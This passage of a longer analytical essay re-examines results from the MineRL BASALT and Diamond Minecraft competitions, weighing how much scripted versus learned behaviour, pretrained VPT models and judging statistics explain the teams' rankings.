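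Both rivals also made some choices by hand. Besides setting the threshold for ending episodes, obsidian removed steps in which the player did nothing and randomly shifted the images sideways to get more variety from the same recordings. NotYourRL left out sneaking and sprinting and ruled out contradictory combinations, such as walking forwards and backwards at once. These choices made learning easier, but the agents still had to work out from the recordings what a cave or a pen was and what order the stages came in.

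Shah and colleagues were pleased that each of the top three did well on a different task, which they took as a sign that the tasks called for different abilities. A scripted agent led one task, imitation led two, and nobody made much progress on the house-building task. These results count against any general claim that scripts beat imitation in 2021.

### How far to trust the 2021 ranking

The contractors who judged the 2021 videos called about 80% of the matches draws, according to Milani and colleagues. Shah and colleagues mention thousands of comparisons but don't give the exact number. If there had been 4,000, split evenly between the four tasks, each task would have had 200 matches with a winner. Every match involves two of the eleven agents, so each agent would have been in about 36 of those 200.

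So many matches were draws partly because the entries resembled each other. Only about five teams used their own methods, and the rest modified or extended the organisers' baseline. On the house task, the eleven scores have a standard deviation of 0.09, much less than the typical uncertainty of about 0.7 for a single entry. Scores would be this close if judges called nearly every match a draw, presumably because neither video showed a house.

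The scores are weak evidence for the order of the top three. If the errors are independent, an uncertainty of 0.7 on each of four tasks gives an uncertainty of about 0.35 on a team's average and about 0.5 on the difference between two teams. KAIROS led obsidian by 0.06, so under these assumptions the chance that KAIROS was the better agent overall is about 55%. Shah and colleagues had similar doubts about the order, although they saw a large difference between the top three and everyone else. The public leaderboard during the contest, which used fewer evaluations, had ranked the teams completely differently.

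KAIROS's win also depended on how the organisers normalised each task's scores. They divided by the spread of the scores or by 1, whichever was larger, and only MakeWaterfall had a spread of about 1. Under the textbook method, which has no minimum divisor, the published scores would give obsidian an average of about 1.3 and put KAIROS fourth with about 0.5. The minimum was still the better choice, because without it the tiny differences on the house task would have counted as much as KAIROS's result on MakeWaterfall. But a team's rank in this contest is weak evidence of which parts of its agent worked.

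The MakeWaterfall result is more reliable, because KAIROS led obsidian by 2.60 on that task, more than two and a half times the uncertainty of about 1.0 on the difference. On the other three tasks, no gap between any two of the top three teams reaches twice that uncertainty.

### KAIROS's own ablation

After the contest, Goecks and colleagues tested their agent against versions with parts removed or replaced. They compared four conditions.

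- The hybrid agent was the full KAIROS agent.
- The engineered agent was the same except that it moved at random instead of using the cloned navigation policy.
- The cloning agent learned everything from the demonstrations and had no classifier, position estimate or state machine.
- The human condition consisted of recordings picked at random from the contest's own demonstrations.

The team prepared ten videos for each condition on each task, 160 in all. Evaluators watched two videos of the same task on a web page and chose which agent had completed it best, which had been fastest and which behaved more like a human. They could also answer "None", which counted as a draw. Seven evaluators filled in 268 forms in total. Their answers about which agent had completed the task best gave the following ratings, on a scale where every contestant starts at 25.

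| Task | Cloning | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 24.32 ± 1.27 | 24.29 ± 1.21 | 25.14 ± 1.19 | 32.90 ± 1.52 |
| MakeWaterfall | 15.16 ± 2.10 | 23.16 ± 1.60 | 26.53 ± 1.39 | 24.39 ± 1.62 |
| Animal pen | 21.87 ± 1.94 | 23.56 ± 1.38 | 26.49 ± 1.48 | 33.89 ± 1.73 |
| House | 19.83 ± 1.92 | 25.81 ± 1.66 | 23.81 ± 1.55 | 39.05 ± 2.53 |
| All tasks | 20.30 ± 1.81 | 24.21 ± 1.46 | 25.49 ± 1.40 | 32.56 ± 1.85 |

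Goecks and colleagues report that the hybrid's rating is 5.3% higher than the engineered agent's and 25.6% higher than the cloning agent's. These percentages have no real meaning, because the starting value of 25 is arbitrary. If every contestant had started at 50, the same 1.28-point gap between the hybrid and the engineered agent would have been 2.6%.

Win probabilities are easier to interpret. The team calculated its ratings with a free Python package, and the documentation for TrueSkill, as the package is called, gives a formula for the chance that contestant A beats contestant B:

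P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is a contestant's rating and σ its uncertainty. The number β describes how much a contestant's performance varies from match to match, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Goecks and colleagues don't state their value of β, so the figures below assume the package's default, 25/6, or about 4.17. For the hybrid against the engineered agent over all tasks, the formula gives

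Φ(1.28 / √(34.72 + 1.96 + 2.13)) = Φ(0.21) ≈ 58%.

The formula ignores draws, and using it for the bottom row treats an average over four tasks as if it were a single rating.

| Task | Hybrid beats cloning | Hybrid beats engineered | Engineered beats cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 55% | 56% | 50% |
| MakeWaterfall | 96% | 70% | 89% |
| Animal pen | 77% | 68% | 60% |
| House | 73% | 38% | 82% |
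| All tasks | 79% | 58% | 73% |

The human players would beat the hybrid about 87% of the time across all tasks. The true chances could be more lopsided than these figures, because by default the rating package expects 10% draws and treats a draw as strong evidence that two contestants are equal. In the documentation's example, a draw between two new players reduces the uncertainty from 8.33 to 6.46, while a win reduces it to 7.17. If the team kept the default setting and evaluators often answered "None", the ratings would have ended up too close together.

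The hybrid and the cloning agent both learned to move from demonstrations, so comparing them shows the combined value of KAIROS's extra parts. Those parts made a large difference in MakeWaterfall and hardly any in FindCave, as the contest scores also suggest. On the animal pen and house tasks, KAIROS's evaluators clearly preferred the hybrid to the cloning agent, but in the contest KAIROS scored only 0.19 and 0.06 above the baseline, respectively. The contest's many draws may have hidden a real advantage, or seven evaluators may have been too few to measure it well.

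The hybrid and engineered agents differ only in the hybrid's navigation policy, which was learned by behavioral cloning, so comparing their scores shows the policy's effect. It seems to have helped most in MakeWaterfall, where the agent has to climb a mountain before its script can start, and an agent moving randomly would have trouble doing that.

### Weaknesses of the ablation

Goecks and colleagues call the engineered agent "pure engineered", but it kept the state classifier and the recorded building sequences. They didn't test an agent that had the handwritten scripts without the labels, or the reverse, so the ablation can't show how much of the hybrid's advantage came from each.

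The value of learned navigation is also uncertain. The gap of 1.28 between the hybrid and the engineered agent is smaller than the uncertainty on either rating. The published overall uncertainties are larger than necessary because they are plain averages of the four per-task uncertainties. Independent errors partly cancel in an average, which would reduce the uncertainties to about 0.70 for the hybrid and 0.74 for the engineered agent. The gap is then about 1.3 times the uncertainty on the difference, which is still weak evidence. The hybrid's advantage over the cloning agent is about 4.5 times the corresponding uncertainty.

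The hybrid was rated higher than the engineered agent on eight of 12 measures, which covered three questions on each of four tasks. If each measure were an independent coin toss, the hybrid would be ahead on at least eight about 19% of the time. The measures are not fully independent, because each form included answers to all three questions.

On the house task, the engineered agent scored higher on all three questions. Its lead of 2.00 on the first is within the uncertainty, so it may be chance, but the training data could also explain it. People in the house demonstrations spend most of their time building, and KAIROS removed every action except movement before training. The house navigation policy may therefore have learned the small steps people take around a half-finished wall. Those steps are little use for finding open ground, which a random walk might find sooner.

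Only the hybrid outperformed cloning on all 12 measures, although Goecks and colleagues claim that the engineered agent did too. In their FindCave ratings, cloning was ahead of the engineered agent as best performer, by 24.32 to 24.29, and as fastest, by 24.65 to 24.16. Both differences are far too small to matter. But FindCave was the task that depended most on the classifier, and the engineered agent, which combined a trained classifier with a scripted ending and random movement, did no better than plain cloning on either measure.

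The 268 forms were spread over six pairings of agents on four tasks, which left only about 11 for each of the 24 combinations. When evaluators compared the cloning and engineered agents in FindCave, they chose the engineered agent 33.3% of the time and the cloning agent 22.2%. These percentages fit nine forms, with three votes for the engineered agent, two for the cloning agent and four for neither. If one of the votes for neither had gone to the cloning agent, the two would have tied.

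The human baseline was also weaker than it sounds. In MakeWaterfall, evaluators preferred the hybrid to the human player 70% of the time and judged it faster 90% of the time. Goecks and colleagues explain that the players in the demonstrations weren't always able or willing to do the task as described, and that people took longer to choose a spot. KAIROS's script beat a random sample of paid players' recordings, which is easier than beating an expert who is trying to win.

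### The 2022 leaderboard

In their retrospective on the 2022 contest, Milani and colleagues report these scores, including those of the two expert players and the agent that acted at random.

| Entry | House | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | FindCave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp | 1.11 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| voggite | −0.18 | 0.43 | −0.20 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
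| Eight other teams | −0.52 to −0.14 | −0.76 to −0.02 | −0.45 to −0.12 | −0.57 to 0.07 | −0.38 to −0.15 |
| Expert player 1 | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 1.94 | 2.17 |
| Expert player 2 | 2.34 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.52 | 2.43 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.42 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.43 | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.16 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.80 | −1.35 |

The text of the same retrospective gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, which must be a mistake, because its four scores average 0.73 and add up to 2.91. Milani and colleagues repeat the 0.73 in *BEDD*, their later analysis of the data.

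GoUp's lead over UniTeam came from construction. Its total score over the four tasks was 2.39 higher, with 1.31 of that from MakeWaterfall and 1.07 from the house. Its small lead on the animal pen almost exactly canceled its deficit in FindCave. GoUp's win was less fragile than KAIROS's, however, because GoUp would still have come first without MakeWaterfall.

The house result is the most striking, because no agent had stood out on that task in 2021. That year, KAIROS's agent replayed a person's building actions without looking at the result and scored about the same as the baseline. GoUp's agent lined itself up with the block grid, used the image to decide which part of the house to build next, and scored 1.53 above its own contest's baseline. The contests had different entrants and judges, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a fixed building routine needs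 some way to check its position and progress to score well.

UniTeam's agent had no scripts for particular tasks. It imitated people by looking up what they had done in similar situations. The team used VPT to turn short stretches of the demonstrations into lists of numbers and did the same for what the agent was currently seeing. The agent then found the recorded situation with the smallest distance

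d = Σ |z_i − z′_i|,

where *z* is the list for the current situation and *z′* the list for the recorded one, and copied the actions that followed. It searched again when the two situations had drifted too far apart, or after 128 steps at the latest, which is 6.4 seconds of play.

This method suits FindCave, for which there were 5,466 recordings. An agent facing a cave could find a recording of a player facing a similar one, then copy that player's actions to enter the cave and press Escape. Houses are much harder to copy this way. The average house demonstration lasts 391 seconds, so the agent would need at least 61 searches to build one, and each search could return a recording of a different player's house.

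UniTeam scored 0.25 higher than GoUp in FindCave, which is too small a difference to show that imitation beat GoUp's cave detector. The two expert players differed by 0.58 on the same task, and both presumably knew how to find a cave. But the result also gives no sign that the detector and state machine were better than copying people. In 2021, KAIROS's classifier had no clear advantage over cloning on this task either.

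Neither winner did well on the animal pen. GoUp had the best score of any agent, 0.28, but the expert players scored more than two points higher. Scripts worked best for actions that had the same result every time, such as pouring water or placing blocks once the agent was standing in the right place. Animals wander, so an agent leading them to a pen has to react to them.

### How reliable the 2022 judges were

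The 2022 judgements are more informative than those from 2021. There were 3,049 of them, and draws were less common, at 28% in FindCave, 31% in MakeWaterfall and 44% in each village task. The organisers collected extra answers for the animal pen because so many were draws. Each of the 17 agents took part in roughly 80 to 110 comparisons per task, compared with about 34 in KAIROS's ablation.

Apart from the switch to Mechanical Turk, the new contestants probably also reduced the share of draws, since a judge rarely has trouble choosing between an expert player and an agent pressing random keys. The organisers chose the pairs that would most reduce the uncertainty in the ratings. Random pairing would have put an expert or the random agent in about a third of the matches, but the actual proportion could be quite different.

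The extra contestants also provide a check on the judges. Both experts scored above every agent on all four tasks, and the random agent came last on all four, so the judges could recognise very good and very bad play. This is weaker evidence that they could tell apart the agents in the middle of the table, where eight teams' averages lie within 0.23 of each other.

Judges may not have watched the videos closely. The organisers expected an answer to take 15 minutes, but the average was just over five. Judges spent about 375 seconds on a house comparison, although a single house video could run for 720 seconds. Many agents may have ended their episodes early, and judges could have skipped long stretches where nothing happened. But a judge in a hurry will notice a finished wall more easily than the wrong kind of wood, which would favour GoUp's macros.

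Consistent with this, one judge preferred a player who had built a house even though that player "failed to use the appropriate type of block". Milani and colleagues picked this judge's written reason at random as an example.

### The ablation nobody ran

The evidence is strongest for scripted construction, which coincides with the winners' largest leads in both years. The evidence for learned navigation is suggestive. KAIROS's agent scored higher with it on three tasks, but the differences were within the margin of error. There is almost no direct evidence for the classifiers. The scripts depended on them to start in the right place, so whatever recognised the mountain top must deserve some of the credit for the waterfalls. Yet the hybrids gained little in FindCave, where recognition mattered most. Milani and colleagues report no ablation of GoUp's agent.

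Two more versions of KAIROS's agent would have separated the labels from the code.

| Version | Movement | Recognising the situation | Rare actions and order of stages | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Cloned | Trained on labels | Scripted | Yes |
| Engineered | Random | Trained on labels | Scripted | Yes |
| Cloning | Cloned | Nothing separate | Cloned | Yes |
| Scripts without labels | Cloned | A timer | Scripted | No |
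| Labels without scripts | Cloned | Trained on labels | Cloned, with the classifier's output as an extra input | No |

The version without labels would replace the classifier with a timer. For MakeWaterfall, the agent might climb for 30 seconds and then run the waterfall script wherever it was. If judges rated this agent about as highly as the hybrid, the labels would have contributed little on that task, and the script would account for most of the score.

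The version without scripts would receive the classifier's 13 outputs along with the image, and would have to learn from the demonstrations how to use them. This might work, since the cloned agents in the 2019 Diamond entry learned when to craft a pickaxe from very few examples, probably because the inventory gave them a clear cue. A signal for "inside cave" might make it just as easy to learn when to throw the snowball. If this agent matched the hybrid, supporters could say that human labels had supplied what the demonstrations lacked and the agent had learned the rest. If it still failed to pour water or end episodes at the right time, the handwritten steps would look much harder to replace.

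Either test would need far more comparisons than KAIROS collected. Suppose one version really beats another 58% of the time, which is the hybrid's estimated win rate against the engineered agent. Researchers would need about 300 matches with a winner to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 44% of matches were draws, as in the 2022 animal pen task, they would need about 540 comparisons for a single pair of agents, twice as many as KAIROS used for all six pairs. The 2022 organisers spent $14,849 on 3,049 judgements, or just under $5 each, so 540 would cost about $2,600 at that price.

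## What changed when contest rules forbade hand-written behaviour

BASALT's rules let teams write behaviour by hand. The organisers of MineRL Diamond restricted it from the start and tightened the restrictions after the first year. In 2021 they ran two versions of the same task, one with the restrictions and one with almost none, and several teams entered both.

A Diamond score is an agent's average total reward over many episodes. The agent earns the reward for each item only once per episode. The first log is worth 1 point, a wooden pickaxe 8, an iron pickaxe 256 and the diamond 1,024. An agent that gets as far as a stone pickaxe and a furnace earns 99 points, one that makes an iron pickaxe earns 547, and one that also finds a diamond earns 1,571.

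### Tightening the rules after 2019

In the first contest, teams could not make an agent switch between sub-policies (separate behaviours for parts of the task) based on a handwritten condition, such as the number of logs it had collected. They could still specify actions by hand if those actions didn't depend on the state of the game, according to the proposal for the second contest, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021).

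*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that all nine top teams reduced the set of actions, for example by removing those that human experts almost never performed. The organisers had changed the game's textures and altered the actions before retraining the finalists' agents, so that agents built around the details of Minecraft would do worse. But the actions still had meaningful names, and teams put a great deal of effort into designing smaller action sets. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) notes that some teams also used small, hand-shaped sub-policies. A committee had to read the entrants' code to find breaches, which took more hours than the organisers had expected.

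For 2020 the organisers prohibited teams from specifying actions or sub-policies by hand in any way. Their proposal gives examples of what a team could no longer do:

- combine actions into a new one, such as "walk forward for 2 seconds"
- write a controller that chooses between two policies by checking whether the agent has a certain item
- apply a handwritten edge detector to the image
- give extra reward for approaching things that look like trees

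The rules still allowed a controller that learned when to switch between behaviours. KAIROS's 2021 agent would have broken them because its state machine switched behaviour on conditions the team had chosen, such as the label "inside cave". GoUp's agent would also have broken them because it lined up its houses by detecting edges.

### Encoding actions as 64 numbers

The organisers also made it very hard to write rules by hand. They replaced each action with a list of 64 numbers that had no readable meaning, and did the same for the agent's inventory, using a method that Guss and colleagues describe.

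1. A network called the encoder, *g*, turns an action *x*, such as walking forwards while turning the camera, into a list of 64 numbers, *g*(*x*).
2. A second network, the decoder, *f*, turns such a list back into an action.
3. The organisers train both networks together to minimise

   L = E_x[ d(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *x*) + H(*g*(*x*), Z) ] + E_z[ H(*f*(*z*), X) ].

4. They convert the human demonstrations with the encoder. During play, the agent outputs 64 numbers and the decoder turns them into an action in the game.
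5. For the final round, they train a new encoding and retrain every finalist's agent from scratch with it.

In the formula, E_x is an average over the original actions, and E_z is an average over random lists of 64 numbers between −1 and 1. Z is the set of all such lists and X is the set of valid actions. The first term, *d*, measures how much an action changes when the networks encode and decode it, so minimising it ensures that the agent can still perform every action. H is a penalty for falling outside a set. For Z it is

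H(*z*, Z) = Σ max(0, |z_i| − 1),

so a list whose only number out of range is 1.3 costs 0.3, and a list entirely within range costs nothing. The last term applies the same kind of penalty to decoded actions, so that any list an agent outputs within the range will produce a valid action. The organisers trained the networks until the error was at most 10⁻¹².

A programmer who can read the data can write a rule that makes planks whenever the agent has a log. Encoding turns the data into lists such as (0.12, −0.87, 0.40, …), so the programmer can't tell which numbers depend on logs or which list would make planks. The rules prohibited teams from trying to work this out, and a team that did so for one encoding would have to start again in the final round. The organisers left the images unencoded to encourage research on learning from pixels.

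### Learning when to switch

Most learning methods also struggled with actions expressed as 64 continuous numbers. Many teams therefore used k-means clustering to group similar recorded actions, and treated the centre of each group as one available action. An agent then chose from perhaps 120 actions. The team NoActionWasted found that using too few groups left out some rare but important actions.

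In *SEIHAI*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that learned much of what KAIROS later wrote by hand. They divided the task into five parts, including chopping trees, making a wooden pickaxe and digging stone, and gave each part its own sub-policy. They trained a network called the scheduler on human demonstrations to choose a sub-policy based on the agent's current state, so it did the job of a state machine without hand-written rules for when to switch.

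Mao and colleagues used the demonstrations to work out how many logs the agent needed, which the organisers allowed. They had also considered a simple handwritten rule that moved the agent on whenever it earned a reward. That could easily have been worse, because the agent earns a reward for its first log but needs at least three logs to make a wooden pickaxe.

The team also handled rare actions without a script. It picked out the demonstration steps that changed a player's inventory, since these include all the crafting. To make a stone pickaxe and a furnace, the agent chose actions from this small set at random until it succeeded, so it didn't need to learn their order. It finished this stage in about 85% of the episodes that reached it.

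The rules didn't remove all human knowledge. The team chose its five parts because it knew how Minecraft's items depend on each other. Guss and colleagues acknowledge that entrants' knowledge of the game still shaped the structure of their agents.

### The fall in scores and a disqualified winner

The average final-round score of the top nine teams fell from 25.84 in 2019 to 16.42 in 2020. The best score rose from 61.61 to 72.51, but the organisers later disqualified the team that achieved it, cit-ec.de. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports in a footnote that the team broke the rules but doesn't specify which one.

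According to the organisers' 2020 report, the team trained a network on human play to pick out objects that lead to rewards, such as tree trunks. The report mentions no handwritten behaviour, so the disqualification isn't evidence that the score came from a hidden script.

Without that team, the best score of 2020 was 39.55, by Mao and colleagues' team, and the top-nine average was about 8.4, counting teams that scored zero. The average had fallen by two-thirds, although teams had the same budget of eight million game steps in both years. This fall can't be used to measure how much the handwritten parts had contributed to scores, because training time also dropped from six days to four, the entrants changed, and the encoding made both learning and scripting harder.

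### One task under two sets of rules

In 2021 the organisers kept the restrictions in a "research" track and added an "intro" track for newcomers. Intro teams could write any behaviour by hand, saw readable actions and inventories, and could train for as long as they liked on any hardware. The best score was 645.55 in the intro track and 76.97 in the research track.

That is a ratio of more than eight, but it exaggerates the difference in ability because the rewards grow so steeply. The intro winner found a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes, and the final reward for those diamonds accounts for 215 of its 645.55 points.

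Six teams appear in the published top ten of both tracks.

| Team | Intro track | Research track, first round | Research track, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 10.55 | 22.97 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 68.12 | 76.97 |
| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 11.08 | 8.84 |
| MCAgent | 323.82 | 17.70 | Not listed |
| xianyu | 79.06 | 16.71 | Not listed |
| PA-P | 69.50 | 54.94 | Not listed |

All six teams did better without the restrictions, so the difference between the tracks doesn't just come from stronger teams choosing the easier one. The gains varied widely, depending on how well each team used the extra freedom. PA-P scored only about a quarter more in the intro track than in the first research round, while zhongguodui scored more than 30 times as much.

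### X3's scripted and learned agents

X3's intro agent was a hybrid much like KAIROS's. It used a behaviour tree, a branching set of handwritten rules for choosing the next action, for every stage except chopping trees. For that stage the team trained a network with Soft Q Imitation Learning, which rewards an agent for staying close to the human demonstrations. The handwritten part included compound actions, such as attacking until the inventory changed or time ran out, and clearing a nearby vein of ore. It also recognised certain blocks by colour. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs and found a diamond in 10%.

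For the research track, X3 had to learn all of this. *JueWu-MC* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent, in which a controller trained by imitation used the encoded inventory to choose a sub-policy. The sub-policies for gathering materials learned partly by practising in the game, while those for crafting learned only by behavioural cloning.

The team changed cloning for the crafting stages in two ways. It first found the most common sequence of actions in the demonstrations and discarded recordings that didn't follow it. This removed cases where people had done different things in the same situation. It then trained several networks on different subsets of the remaining recordings and had them vote on each action, so that one network's mistake was less likely to spoil the sequence. When the team removed this method in an ablation, the agent's performance clearly dropped.

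Lin and colleagues also compare their agent, stage by stage, with the one from Mao and colleagues. Each figure below is the share of attempts that completed a stage after completing the one before. The stage names come from Mao and colleagues, and the last two stages are unnamed in the comparison.

| Stage | Mao and colleagues' agent (2020) | X3's learned agent (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 64% | 92% |
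| Wooden pickaxe | 78.6% | 96% |
| Cobblestone | 78.3% | 96% |
| Stone pickaxe and furnace | 84.7% | 87% |
| Iron ore | 23% | 46% |
| Stage 6 | 0% | 11% |
| Stage 7 | 0% | 0% |

Multiplying X3's first four figures gives about 74% as the share of the learned agent's attempts that got through the stone pickaxe and furnace stage. Only 34% found iron ore, and about 4% completed the sixth stage. X3's scripted agent made an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs, so most of the gap between the two agents came from the underground stages. The learned agent was good at the crafting stages that a script handles most easily.

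These figures imply an average score slightly above 100, higher than the official 76.97. Lin and colleagues say that their agent scored over 100 in their own tests and that an update to the contest software lowered its official score. The stage figures probably describe its performance before the update.

An agent also gets the least practice in the underground stages. Eight million steps are enough for about 444 full-length episodes, and an agent that rarely finds iron has few chances to learn what to do with it. X3's two results therefore fit the view that scripts make up for scarce data and computing power. But they don't show how much the scripts alone contributed, because in the intro track the team also had readable data and no training limit.

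### An unrestricted winner without a state machine

WinOrGoHome won the intro track with an agent that learned its behaviour by reinforcement learning, without a behaviour tree or separate sub-policies. But the team designed the agent's 20 actions by hand and used its knowledge of Minecraft to block some of them at times. The team also wrote a more detailed reward system to teach the agent how items depend on each other.

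Kanervisto and colleagues report that this agent trained on 2.5 billion frames, about 312 times the research track's limit of eight million steps. At 20 frames a second, that is about four years of continuous play, compared with about 111 hours. This difference in training is the strongest reason not to treat the scores as a measure of handwritten knowledge.

The winning team's research entry used only imitation learning. It was based on NoActionWasted's 2020 agent, which had scored 12.79, and several changes raised the score to 22.97. One change gave more weight to steps where the encoded inventory changed a lot, such as crafting steps. The team changed other things at the same time, so the rise doesn't show whether this weighting helped.

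Results from the intro track give mixed support for hybrids. X3's mostly scripted agent was far better than any agent in the research track, but it lost to an agent that learned which actions to take. With enough practice and a reward to learn from, an agent still needed a person to choose a good set of actions and rewards, but not to script the order of the steps. BASALT teams could not use this approach because they had no reward to train on.

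The comparison needed two more agents, one combining X3's script with only eight million steps of practice and the other training on encoded data for 2.5 billion frames. If the first still scored in the hundreds, the handwritten rules would account for most of the performance, whereas a similar score from the second would mean that the training did.

### A script with ten minutes of training

One of the organisers' own examples, AIcrowd's *Behavioural cloning baseline for the Intro track*, partly fills this gap. It is a small hybrid agent that newcomers could run in a web browser. It learns to chop trees by imitating human recordings, which takes less than ten minutes of training, and follows a script for the rest.

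The cloned network controls the agent for 2,000 steps, or 100 seconds. The script then takes over, whether or not the agent has any wood. The agent makes planks, sticks and a crafting table, looks down, jumps and places the table underneath. It tilts its view up one degree, because a bug prevents crafting while it looks straight down at the table. It then makes a wooden pickaxe and digs downwards for 600 steps. The script lasts about 800 steps and never checks the image or the inventory.

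This is the same kind of design as the untested version of KAIROS's agent with a timer in place of the classifier. It scores 8.6 on average, about a quarter of the 35 points an agent has once it gets cobblestone. That would have placed it ninth in the first round of the 2021 research track, just ahead of an entry with 8.55. The baseline had readable actions, which the research entries didn't, but it hadn't trained for long. A short script can therefore help an agent as much as a good deal of learning, even when the agent trains only briefly.

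The cleanest evidence still comes from the 2019 cloning entry, which improved after the contest when its team hard-coded only the crafting.

### Scripts for a task with a reward

Scripts also helped in Diamond, where the reward specifies exactly which items count and how much each is worth. This suggests that at least some of their value in BASALT came from carrying out the task, not just from making up for demonstrations that failed to convey the goal.

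Kanervisto and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to how rarely the important actions occur. An agent needs to make a wooden pickaxe only once per episode, but a programmer can write the crafting step as a single if-then rule. The organisers found that the research entries failed at this step in many of their attempts, while the best intro agent did not. Chopping a tree is harder to program than to learn because the agent has to find a tree and walk up to it. KAIROS and GoUp divided their agents into scripted and learned parts in a similar way.

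The organisers mention a similar result from the NetHack Challenge, a dungeon-game contest in which handwritten agents beat learning agents by a considerable margin.

However, a reward can specify a goal completely and still be hard to learn from. WinOrGoHome added its own rewards, although the official ones already defined the score. These didn't change what counted as success, but they gave the agent more guidance along the way. Some of the handwritten code in BASALT may have done the same, such as the rule that KAIROS's agent should look for open ground before building a pen.

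Diamond also lacks the parts of BASALT that most strongly suggest a failure of specification. An episode ends automatically when the agent gets the diamond, dies or runs out of time, so the agent never has to decide when to stop. Nobody judges whether the items it crafts suit their surroundings. The Diamond results make it more likely that KAIROS's waterfall script and GoUp's building macros mainly solved execution problems, but they provide no evidence on whether an agent could have learned from demonstrations when to stop in a cave or which materials suit a village.

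### KAIROS without its state machine

KAIROS dropped its scripted approach for BASALT 2022, although the rules still allowed scripts. The team entered a new method, Preference-Based IQ-Learning, which combines demonstrations with people's comparisons of the agent's attempts.

The agent starts from the VPT network and plays in the game throughout training. People watch pairs of videos of its attempts and choose the better one. An added part of the network learns a reward from these choices using the Bradley–Terry model. This model is the formula for human choices from Jeon and colleagues, applied to two options with β = 1. If the network predicts a total reward of 2 for attempt A and 1 for attempt B, the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make people's actual choices more probable.

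The agent then learned how good each action was using both IQ-Learn, the imitation method obsidian had used in 2021, and reinforcement learning on the reward learned from the comparisons. The team also penalised the agent for straying from the recorded human actions and for changing its behaviour too much between rounds of training. Unlike the 2021 agent, this one could learn from people what counted as a good waterfall.

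It performed about as well as the organisers' cloning baseline.

| Entry in 2022 | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |

KAIROS was slightly ahead on two tasks and behind on the other two. The 0.04 difference in the averages is too small to matter, since the two expert players' averages differed by 0.26. The team came ninth of eleven and won one of the research prizes.

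The result makes it less likely that KAIROS won in 2021 only because it was an unusually strong team. Its most striking change was in MakeWaterfall, where it had used a script to finish far ahead of everyone else and was now just below a behavioural-cloning baseline. Scores from different years can't be compared exactly, but the team's position on that task clearly changed.

One entry isn't enough evidence that learning from preferences works worse than scripting. The algorithm was new, and the contest limited it to about a day of computing and two and a half hours of live feedback per task, enough for 150 comparisons if each took a minute. Milani and colleagues don't report results for a version of the agent without the preferences, so the comparisons may have improved the agent's performance or had no effect.

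VPT and the judges were also new in 2022. To measure what KAIROS lost by changing its method, the organisers would have had to include its 2021 agent among that year's contestants, as they did with the two expert players and the random agent.

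## Whether larger pretrained models removed the need for scripts

If KAIROS wrote scripts only because it lacked data and computing power, a team that starts from a large pretrained model should need fewer scripts. The 2022 contest was the first test of this, because every entrant received VPT. Researchers have since tried larger models on the same four tasks and on the diamond task.

### How OpenAI trained VPT

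Behavioural cloning needs the action a player took at each step, but online videos show only the screen. *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, by Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), describes how to recover the missing actions.

1. Contractors played Minecraft while the team recorded their screens, key presses and mouse movements.
2. The team used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action at each moment from the images before and after it.
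3. A search for Minecraft videos turned up about 270,000 hours. A filter trained on 8,800 labelled images removed stretches with logos, players' faces or other game modes, which left about 70,000 hours.
4. The inverse dynamics model labelled these videos with actions, and the team trained VPT on them by behavioural cloning.

The method works because inferring a past action is easier than choosing the next one. For a clip of *T* images, the inverse dynamics model estimates

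p(a_t | o_1, …, o_T),

while VPT has to estimate

π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t),

without the images that come after step *t*. If a block of dirt disappears in those later images, the player was digging. VPT sees only the block, and has to guess whether the player wants to dig it up, walk past it or build on it.

Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy. It correctly predicted 90.6% of key presses in recordings it hadn't trained on. Their later experiments suggest that 100 hours of recorded play, costing about $2,000, might have been enough. The cloning was much more expensive, taking nine days on 720 graphics cards, or 6,480 card-days, whereas BASALT allowed each team four card-days on an older card.

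Without further training, VPT could cross uneven ground and swim, whereas KAIROS had written a subroutine to get its agent out of water. VPT was much worse at crafting. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

The team also trained versions of VPT on different amounts of video. Only those trained on more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables. After fine-tuning on recordings of people building houses, only the version trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. That version also had about seven times as many parameters as the others, so the extra data may not fully explain this result. Still, common behaviour appeared before rare behaviour, as the scarcity view predicts.

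### Fine-tuning VPT in the 2022 contest

The organisers' baseline fine-tuned VPT by behavioural cloning on each task's recordings, without scripts. It averaged −0.32, below eight of the eleven teams. The random agent and the two expert players give a sense of how far the baseline got on each task. The share of the distance from random play to expert play that it covered is

(baseline − random) / (experts − random).

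For FindCave, this is (−0.43 + 1.80) / (2.23 + 1.80), or 34%. It is 31% for MakeWaterfall, 26% for the animal pen and 21% for the house. VPT therefore got furthest on FindCave, which is mostly walking, and least far on the house, which is mostly building. The differences are modest and come from ratings rather than success rates, but the order is as expected under the scarcity view.

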